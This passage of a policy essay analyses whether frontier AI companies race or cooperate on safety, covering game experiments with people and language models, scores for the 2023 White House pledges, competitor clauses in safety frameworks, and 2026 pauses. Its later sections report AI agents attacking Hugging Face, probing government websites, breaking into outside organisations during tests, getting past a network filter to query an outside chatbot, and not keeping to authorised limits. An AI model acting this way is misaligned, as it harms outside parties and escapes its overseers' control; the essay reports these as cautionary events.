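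The winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which it had been unsafe. The researchers planned to compare maximums of 60 and 90 per cent and expected people to be safer at 90, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of how much risk each person liked to take also did not predict how they played. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of 10 per cent, which did behave differently. Most of the paper's figures suggest that this group took more risks than the others, although one caption gives the opposite direction.

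The prize structure may explain part of this, because a small advantage was worth so much that even careful people had a good reason to take one risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who was unsafe only once would beat a rival who was always safe, while taking a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. The player could expect about 99 units on average, compared with 59 from staying safe and splitting the prize.

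In comparisons the researchers hadn't planned, the odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after a rival had made one. Players who started unsafely also tended to take more risks later. The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

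The players' responses to rivals fit the idea that safety depends partly on what companies expect of each other. But the researchers warn that each choice also reflected everything earlier in the race, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a rival's last move. Players also couldn't make promises, so the experiment didn't test pledges. Unlike in either of the simple games, two players who were both unsafe earned more in each round than two who were both safe, and the only reason to be safe was the risk to one's own winnings.

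### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, a team that included both researchers from the human experiment, had seven language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Each model played 30 two-player races against itself, and the team compared the first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
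|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People and models with similar average rates of unsafe choices could still behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost as often as people were, but its rival's last move was a much weaker predictor of its next choice. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in 33 per cent of its decisions, including nearly all the low-risk ones and almost none of the high-risk ones. People differed more from one another than most models did from run to run.

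Models also made more unsafe choices when told to play an executive who was more willing to take risks. The share of unsafe choices was between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious one. In a smaller set of races with three, four or five players, adding players didn't consistently make the models more or less safe. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races can't isolate the effect of extra competition.

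The researchers also tested whether a model understood the game by putting 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 16.7 per cent. When the researchers gave it the correct figures for each possible move, its unsafe choices rose from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent. A model can therefore make a plausible series of moves without understanding the payoffs.

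Neither experiment shows what a real AI company would do. A company has directors, investors, customers and lawyers, and its decisions take months. It can talk to its rivals, hire their staff and ask for new laws, and its failures can harm people outside the race. Fernández Domingos and Han list several of these differences, and Pham and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the models and instructions they tested. The human results are still a useful warning that people may copy a rival's risks even when they could lose a lot themselves. The results for language models are mainly a reason to distrust simulations that use them in place of people.

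### How to tell which game the companies are in

In July 2026 Axios called the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI might be safer if everyone slowed down but any company that slowed alone would risk defeat. That description fits the assurance game equally well, since a company that is careful alone gets 0 in both games. The games differ in whether a company would slow down if it knew that its rivals had, and the employees who say that nobody can stop alone haven't said what their companies would do in that case.

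A fast release schedule or a chief executive's call for regulation doesn't settle the matter either. Companies that expect their rivals to race will race in both games. They may also support an enforceable rule in both games, because a rule that made everyone careful would give each of them 3 instead of 1.

The most useful evidence would come from times when a company had good reason to believe that its rivals were holding back. Using the time to finish its own tests would suggest an assurance game, while bringing a release forward to win its rivals' customers would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. An observer would have to rule out other explanations, such as a recent accident that made the company pause or a shortage of money that made it hurry.

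A change in inspection could also help show whether companies need only better information about their rivals or also penalties for cheating. Suppose outside experts began to confirm how long each company tested its models, but nobody could fine a company for testing too little. If companies then tested for longer, better information was probably enough. If they did so only after a regulator introduced fines, the temptation to cheat was probably the bigger problem. Publicity complicates this test, because a bad report can drive away customers and so act as a penalty.

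Safeguards that outsiders can't see also help show why a company is careful. A company that wants to be careful as long as its rivals are will maintain these safeguards once it trusts those rivals, whereas one that only wants to avoid punishment will spend its money on what inspectors and journalists can check. Former employees or documents from a lawsuit might later show which of these a company did.

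The wording of a conditional promise can also suggest whether a company would hold back if its rivals did. A company in an assurance game has reason to reserve the right to drop its promise if its rivals stop being careful. If it also wants the right to resume work while they are still waiting, it is probably more interested in getting ahead. Outsiders can also look at how long an early release keeps its advantage. A lead of a few weeks is worth little if customers switch as soon as a better model appears, but it may be worth cutting a test short for if they sign contracts for years.

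Companies may differ in their willingness to hold back if their rivals did, and that willingness may change over time. A company might gladly match its rivals' six weeks of testing for an ordinary chatbot, because another release will follow in a few months. It might be less willing to do so for a system it expected to end the race.

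## Whether the companies kept their 2023 pledges

A company can judge whether to believe a rival's next promise by how the rival kept its last one. Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 pledges, scoring all sixteen White House signatories on what they had published by 31 December 2024.

### How the sixteen companies scored

A company earned a point on one of the study's thirty items if its own documents, such as blog posts, technical reports and security policies, gave enough evidence that it had done what the item described. The team ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence it was judged on. For items about a particular model, the team assessed the company's flagship.

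OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Amazon and Meta each earned 20. IBM earned 16, Nvidia and Salesforce 15 each, and Cohere 13. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI earned between 11 and 14. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, earned 4.

The averages for the eight pledges varied even more:

| Pledge | Average score |
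|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score partly results from the scoring method, which gave the points for labelling even to the half of the companies that made no models that produce sound or images. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 per cent, higher than the average for any other pledge.

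The bottom score is uncertain because the study's summary gives the average for protecting weights as 17 per cent, not 23. Palantir's score would account for the difference, since the table of results gives the company full marks and the text gives it zero. On either figure, this pledge had the least public evidence that companies had kept it, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned only two of its three points.

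Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, 69 per cent to 45. The two higher-scoring groups are largely the same companies, since six of the seven July signatories had joined the Forum by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, so signing early doesn't seem to explain much by itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's business better.

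### What a public score can miss

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it without publishing enough to show this. Cohere and Stability AI, for example, got the point for testing by outsiders but not for testing by their own staff. It seems unlikely that either company hired outside experts to attack its model but never did such testing in-house.

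A company could score zero without breaking its pledge. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish anything. It can be sensible for a company not to disclose how it protects its weights, although the researchers note that at least one company found a way to publish evidence for each of the three items. The July 2023 pledges on testing, weights and reporting also covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, while the researchers scored every company's flagship model.

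A score based on a company's own documents can also be too generous, because it can't reflect what insiders report. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week before releasing the model in 2024. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

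### Other assessments, 2024 to 2026

Journalists had made rougher checks in July 2024, on the first anniversary of the pledges. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies could cite red-teaming, watermarks and spending on safety research, but had less evidence of sharing information, rewarding outside reports of flaws and reporting publicly. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* calls the progress welcome, with big caveats, and says it wasn't clear what the pledges had changed.

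MLex, a news service on regulation, also collected updates from the original signatories, who described internal and external testing before release. Former employees and board members meanwhile warned lawmakers that huge investments could undermine the promises. After Donald Trump won the election that November, FedScoop asked the signatories whether they would keep the pledges made to his predecessor, and only some of the sixteen explicitly said yes.

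The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" because public reassurances from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It also found that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened earlier promises to pause.

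These grades don't measure compliance with the 2023 pledges. Only four of the nine companies signed them in July 2023, and the index covers subjects outside the pledges, such as military use and whistleblower protection. The institute also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panellists share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalised companies that release their models' weights and leave safety controls to the customer.

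The index is more useful for following companies over time. Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and the 2026 edition, Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 to 2.66 out of 4.3. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each rose by about a quarter of a point or less, and xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The indicators changed somewhat between editions, so the small rises may not reflect real improvement. We would expect larger rises if the leading companies were pushing one another to improve quickly.

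### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented accusation of a broken pledge is that Google published its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google released the model without the report on 25 March 2025, saying that it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". According to Fortune (2025), the White House pledge on public reporting almost certainly covered the model, given Google's claims about it.

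Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the finished version launched. But according to TIME, the company had by then made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, 22 days after the release. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. The results showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google wrote that outsiders had also tested the model, but didn't name them.

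On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, called the delay in reporting "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers and the dates of their tests.

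Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks", some of them by the British government's AI Security Institute. It now named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it told TIME that it had given the model to the institute only after the March release.

The parliamentarians' complaint about delay is morally reasonable, but it is hard to prove that the delay broke a pledge. The White House text sets no deadline for reports, and the request for a fixed timetable suggests that the Seoul promise didn't set a clear one either. Their complaint about the testers was stronger, because Google identified the testers only after five months and a journalist's questions. Google's answer also left the main safety question open. The company may well have tested thoroughly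 before 25 March, as Doshi said, but the institute's work can't have influenced the decision to release.

A late report gives competitors almost no reassurance. A company with a model nearly ready in March 2025 could not know how carefully Google had tested its model when deciding whether to finish its own tests. It might have released its model before Google published the full results.

Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all that year. OpenAI released Deep Research in February and published its safety report 22 days later. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by late August. Browne warned of a "dangerous race" if leading companies treated the commitments as optional. These lapses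 are consistent with that warning, but nobody has shown that one company held back a report because another had.

### Cheap promises and dear ones

A company would lose little by keeping some promises, but keeping others would take scarce staff, delay a release or expose something embarrassing. Several of the items that Wang and colleagues scored fall fairly clearly into one of these two groups.

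| What the company had to do | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| Report what its model can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are unsuitable | 15 |
| Have outsiders red-team its model | 8 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for every danger on the list | 2 |

The companies almost always kept the promises that were easy to keep. Describing what a model can do also advertises it, as the researchers more or less acknowledge when they attribute the perfect score for doing so to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every listed danger, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves.

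Secrecy explains some of this gap, because a company can run tests without publishing them. It can't explain the gap in what companies reported publicly, because failing to publish a result itself breaks a pledge. All sixteen companies reported their models' abilities, but only five published safety evaluations. Those five were all among the seven that signed in July 2023, so most of the original signatories kept this more demanding pledge in some form.

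Companies can also make a demanding pledge easier to keep by interpreting it narrowly. They had pledged to encourage outsiders to find flaws, and many already paid rewards for ordinary software bugs. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the pledge but excluded important problems, including jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak may reveal a weakness that nobody knows how to fix, while a flaw in a website is usually quick to repair. Salesforce counted its reward programme towards the pledge without specifying that it covered AI systems, and Wang's team gave the company no point.

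As in the simple games, keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice doesn't show whether a company would rather pull ahead or is waiting for its rivals to cooperate. Only promises that do require one help to show this, and there is the least public evidence about whether companies kept those.

### How safety frameworks spread

If shared promises persuade companies to adopt costly practices, the effect is most likely to show in the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In October, OpenAI described the framework it was developing, which it adopted before the end of the year. Google DeepMind followed in 2024. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the commitments that governments announced in Seoul on 21 May 2024 drew on these three companies' frameworks. Sixteen companies had thus jointly promised to follow the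 practice about eight months after Anthropic began it.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by November 2025, months after the deadline set in Seoul, eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then still had not published the framework they promised. The eight included all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that one of the three, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), still had not published one. Some companies did not keep this promise even though it had a deadline and anyone could check whether they had published a framework.

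The twelve frameworks that did appear are often weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. They object more strongly to the vague wording, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell later whether it kept its word.

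The order of events fits imitation well. The second and third companies to adopt a framework were among Anthropic's closest competitors, and they did so within months, as Amodei's race to the top would predict. But OpenAI was already describing its framework about a month after Anthropic's appeared. It could have borrowed the idea in that time, though the gap is short enough to suggest that OpenAI had started on its own.

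Government pressure better explains why more companies adopted frameworks. At least three had them before the Seoul summit and twelve had them by the end of 2025, after ministers had gathered the companies and set a deadline. The institute's panel also links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Pressure explains less about the first frameworks, since the White House pledges didn't ask for them. Officials may still have had some influence, because companies knew that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety in November 2023.

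The companies may also have acted for their own reasons. A developer that expects its models to become dangerous needs a procedure for deciding when to stop, whatever its rivals do, and the first three to adopt one were among the developers with the strongest models. This explains the later adopters less well, since many of them published their procedures within the same year and a half.

Most likely, the leading companies moved first out of some combination of conviction and rivalry, and governments then brought in many of the rest. There is little sign of the mechanism that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described, in which a company gives something up because it now trusts others to do the same, and none of these studies documents a case of it. Publishing a framework takes a few people some months, but a company has to make the larger sacrifice, withholding a model, only when a model reaches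 a threshold.

Labelling AI-generated images is perhaps a better example of rivals moving together. Of the eight signatories that made models for sound or images, six sat on the steering committee of an industry coalition that sets a technical standard for labels. All six got full marks for this pledge. Of the two companies not affiliated with the coalition, Stability AI got 75 per cent and Apple got zero. The shared standard may have helped, as may the fairly low cost of labelling, but the companies that joined may also have been the ones that already meant to label their images.

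A company that adopts a more expensive practice can leave an opening for its rivals. David Evan Harris (2024), a technology policy scholar, told a Senate committee that Facebook had reduced the number of viral videos on its platforms in 2018, and that TikTok "happily stepped into" the gap. This suggests that rivals won't copy every responsible practice, but it isn't evidence against joint pledges, because Facebook had made no agreement with TikTok.

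### What is missing without a comparison group

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledges had changed a company's behavior. Wang and colleagues measured each company once, more than a year after most of them had signed, and nobody had scored the same thirty items in June 2023, before the first pledges. OpenAI, for example, might have earned its 25 points even if it had never signed.

A measurement from before the pledges would help, but it would not be enough to show their effect without a comparison with similar companies that did not sign. Suppose the share of signatories that had hired outside testers rose from 40 per cent in mid-2023 to 70 per cent by the end of 2024. If the share among similar non-signatories rose from 40 to 65 per cent over the same period, because customers had begun to ask for such tests, the pledges would account for only about 5 points of the signatories'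 30-point increase.

Almost every leading American developer signed, so there is no group of non-signers to compare them with. xAI comes closest, as it joined only in Seoul. Its failing grade in 2026 is weak evidence that the White House pledges led to the better grades of OpenAI and Google, because xAI is a single company with a different owner and history, and Inflection signed in July 2023 and still scored 37 per cent.

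Without a comparison, it is equally hard to show that the pledges are useless. A pledge can work by stopping a company from dropping a practice under pressure. That company's score would stay flat, while the score of a company without a pledge would have fallen. Pledges can also raise standards among companies that never signed, which would make the signatories look no better than the others.

It is even harder to tell whether making a pledge jointly matters. That would require a comparison with companies that had made the same pledge alone, at about the same time, with similar models and similar rivals. The public reports that Wang's team wanted six months after each pledge would at least have recorded what each company changed, but they would have relied on the company's own account of what it would have done anyway.

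## What companies did when rivals moved ahead or held back

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each describe in their safety frameworks how their safeguards, or the value of those safeguards, depend on what other developers do. In 2026, several companies also had to decide whether to carry on while a competitor held back.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and sorted dangerous capabilities into two levels. High capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical capability could open up new ones. Systems with High capability needed sufficient safeguards before release, and systems with Critical capability also needed them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable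 safeguards.

The full terms are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this. It can then lower its safeguards for that type of capability, but only if:

- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

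OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, and it does stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful company. But OpenAI's lower limit still depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI normally required 80. If a rival released a similar model with safeguards worth 30, the last condition would let OpenAI go down to 31. Only the condition about overall risk could keep it higher, and OpenAI itself assesses that risk.

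Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards for a dangerous model, it also considers the "baseline risk" from similar models that other companies have released. The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to this review, so a rival's careless release could make a safeguard seem less necessary without any public announcement.

The competitor clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, Fortune (2025) reported. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) object to the whole policy in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. If they are right, the clause loosens a policy that already left OpenAI a lot of freedom.

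### Google DeepMind's argument about weak links

Google DeepMind worried about the same problem but wrote no separate exception. Its *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls the protection of model weights a collective-action problem, because one developer's security does much less for society if the others are lax. It therefore recommends minimum levels of security for the whole field. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) extends the argument to other safeguards, some of which would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

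This argument is convincing for theft. If two companies have equally capable models and one guards its weights badly, thieves will target that company, and better security at the other will do little to keep the capability from them. The argument is much weaker for a model that misbehaves on its own. A company that watches its own AI agents closely can stop them from breaking into other people's computers, even if its rivals are careless.

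The framework's detailed tests partly follow this distinction. When Google DeepMind decides whether it has made a model hard enough to misuse, it may consider which similar models the public can already use and how well their makers have protected them. It reasons that releasing another model probably adds little risk if others are as capable and have few safeguards. The company does not list rivals' models among its considerations for releasing a model that could greatly speed up AI research.

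For security, though, Google DeepMind may accept protection that matches what other companies give similar models. This is a lower standard than OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than a careless rival's. Google DeepMind's framework also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best-protected of those models or the worst.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic at first appeared to promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier Responsible Scaling Policy set required safeguards for each capability level. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment lasted until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

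Anthropic now argues that some of the old commitments only make sense if other companies make them too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The company now relies more on public disclosure in place of its old promise. It publishes reports on the risks of its models, with a procedure for outside review, and a list of safety goals called a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic (2026) presented these changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to Anthropic's record of changes, it had reached two of its goals by 2 April. One of them, which a company can meet without falling behind its rivals, was to write an internal report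 on how new rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards.

The Anthropic employee who led the drafting had pushed for the change for about a year, and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the employee admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was giving up that freedom ("binding ourselves to the mast"), and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

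Some readers found this unconvincing. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier explanation of policies like Anthropic's, in which a company delays its work if the necessary safeguards aren't ready. The reader thought it would be "kinda weird" if this had secretly meant that a company would delay only when others did. *Side by side comparison of RSP versions*, written after about an hour spent reading every version, describes a disappointing shift from commitments, many of which its author believed Anthropic had broken, to something more like a reporting policy. The author also thought this was to some extent inevitable.

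The drafter has a fair point about the text, since a competitor's lawyers could have found the warning. If they did, the promise was never as reassuring to competitors as it seemed to the public. Any rivals who missed it relied for more than two years on a firmer promise than Anthropic had made.

The new condition may also rarely apply. In November Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If a few months doesn't count as a significant lead, Anthropic will almost never have one. It would then be free to continue whenever the race was close, which is when companies are under the most pressure to cut tests short. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February but kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

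Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse. But they didn't need one, since OpenAI had published its competitor clause ten months earlier. The first three companies to adopt safety frameworks now all have policies that take account of less careful rivals. They may have arrived at these policies independently, but companies can copy each other's exceptions at least as easily as their safeguards.

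### Honest cooperation or an excuse

A company in an assurance game has good reason to want a clause like OpenAI's, and stating the condition openly is more honest than making an absolute promise it would break under pressure. The clause might also discourage a careless release, because a rival that expects others to respond in kind has less to gain from moving first.

The clause would also appeal to a company that always wanted weaker safeguards. It could wait for a rival to behave badly, then describe its own change as a response. With enough developers, it wouldn't have to wait long, and each company would end up following the least careful one. For example, if each of ten rivals has an independent 10 per cent chance of making a careless release in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 per cent.

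Judging each company's added risk separately makes this worse. In a hypothetical case, a careless release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1 to 5 per cent. Five other companies relax their safeguards in response, and each adds half a percentage point. Each can reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they raise the chance to 7.5 per cent. OpenAI's condition refers to the overall risk but covers only how much OpenAI's own adjustment would increase it.

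Whether a clause can tighten a company's safeguards as well as loosen them is a clue to why the company wrote it. OpenAI may require less of itself after a rival's careless release, but the clause doesn't oblige it to restore its safeguards if the rival improves, or to take extra care when everyone else is being careful. A company that wanted mutual restraint would presumably want its promise to work in both directions. But the duties to confirm the facts and announce the change would be inconvenient for a company that was only looking for an excuse.

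### Anthropic's offer in June

In a blog post on 4 June 2026, Anthropic's head of internal research, Marina Favaro, and its head of policy wrote that the company expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). This conditional offer differed from pledges that reserve the right to do less on safety if rivals are careless.

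Anthropic made the offer because it thought AI might soon be able to design its own successors without human help, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and it wanted the world to have the option of slowing down first. Anthropic would have to give something up only after its rivals had stopped.

That was unlikely to happen soon. As Felstead describes the terms, several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. None of these arrangements existed. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer who had criticised the offer in June calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

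The developer is right that the offer proves little about Anthropic's intentions, since a company that never wanted to stop could have made it safely. The wording was also cautious, because "we expect that we would" is weaker than "we will". Still, if every leading rival did stop and Anthropic carried on, people would have a clear statement to hold against the company.

OpenAI, by contrast, argued in a report published the day before Anthropic's post that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, "not private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By the end of July, Altman was telling reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' letter, Axios reported. The two companies' statements had moved closer, but neither company had made its own slowdown conditional on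 a specific action by the other.

### Mythos and the government's delays

When Anthropic made its offer, it was already holding back a model, though no one had promised to do the same. In April it revealed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held the model back from February to June. In October Amodei wrote on X that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

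This is the most expensive voluntary restraint that Anthropic claims for 2026, although outsiders can't easily check how large its lead was. Because the danger came from the model's own abilities, a careless release was likely to harm people and turn the government against the company, so Anthropic also had some selfish reasons to wait.

The government soon imposed delays of its own. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to postpone its full release and divide access into restricted tiers. These delays show that an outside authority can hold back two rivals in the same period, but not that either company would have waited voluntarily.

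### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's voluntary pauses mostly followed its own accidents. Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI described a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

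Anthropic stopped some of its own higher-risk training for several weeks that summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had just disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, so it may not have been simply following another company. Other rivals carried on, including SpaceXAI, which released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, as 9to5Mac reported.

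OpenAI's September pause was wider, covering most training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI paused because of what its own agents had done. The company later claimed that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage but gave no figure.

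At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, so withholding it was a sacrifice. But customers would have had little use for an agent that ignored its instructions, and another attack on outsiders could have cost OpenAI far more than a month of lost sales.

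OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and claimed that the last of them ranked first in a ranking of coding agents. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If these companies had only been waiting for a competitor to slow down, OpenAI's pause gave them a chance to slow down too.

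But the releases don't prove that Google or Anthropic took advantage of OpenAI's pause. Frontier models take months to prepare, and nobody has shown that either company brought a release forward or cut its tests short because OpenAI had paused. Both also had other rivals, so one company's pause may not have been enough to reassure them.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The company wanted to meet a higher safety standard, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

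Anthropic used the delay of its next model to move staff to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that dozens of technical employees had already left capability work for projects on security, monitoring and alignment (making models act as people intend), and more than 100 others were following. The company also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

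Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks of lost work is worth roughly twelve at the earlier pace.

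The actual loss is probably smaller. Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would offset part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough.

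The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock market listing makes the delay more believable. In it, the company told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Even the developer at Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing date also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei presented it as an example to others.

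Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. A major index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

OpenAI responded within hours with Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits, but it did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's. Google had released its latest model twelve days earlier. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, one of its product leaders, had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic wanted to slow.

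### Whether a worried company could just stop

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, has objected that a company worried about AI could just stop building it. Anthropic answers that one company stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a better way to make decisions. It also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

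The events of 2026 support part of Sinofsky's objection. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to sell, yet neither company collapsed. Five months after ending the hold on Mythos, Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing on record, raising about $81 billion. It is therefore hard to believe a company that claims it can't be cautious at all until its rivals agree.

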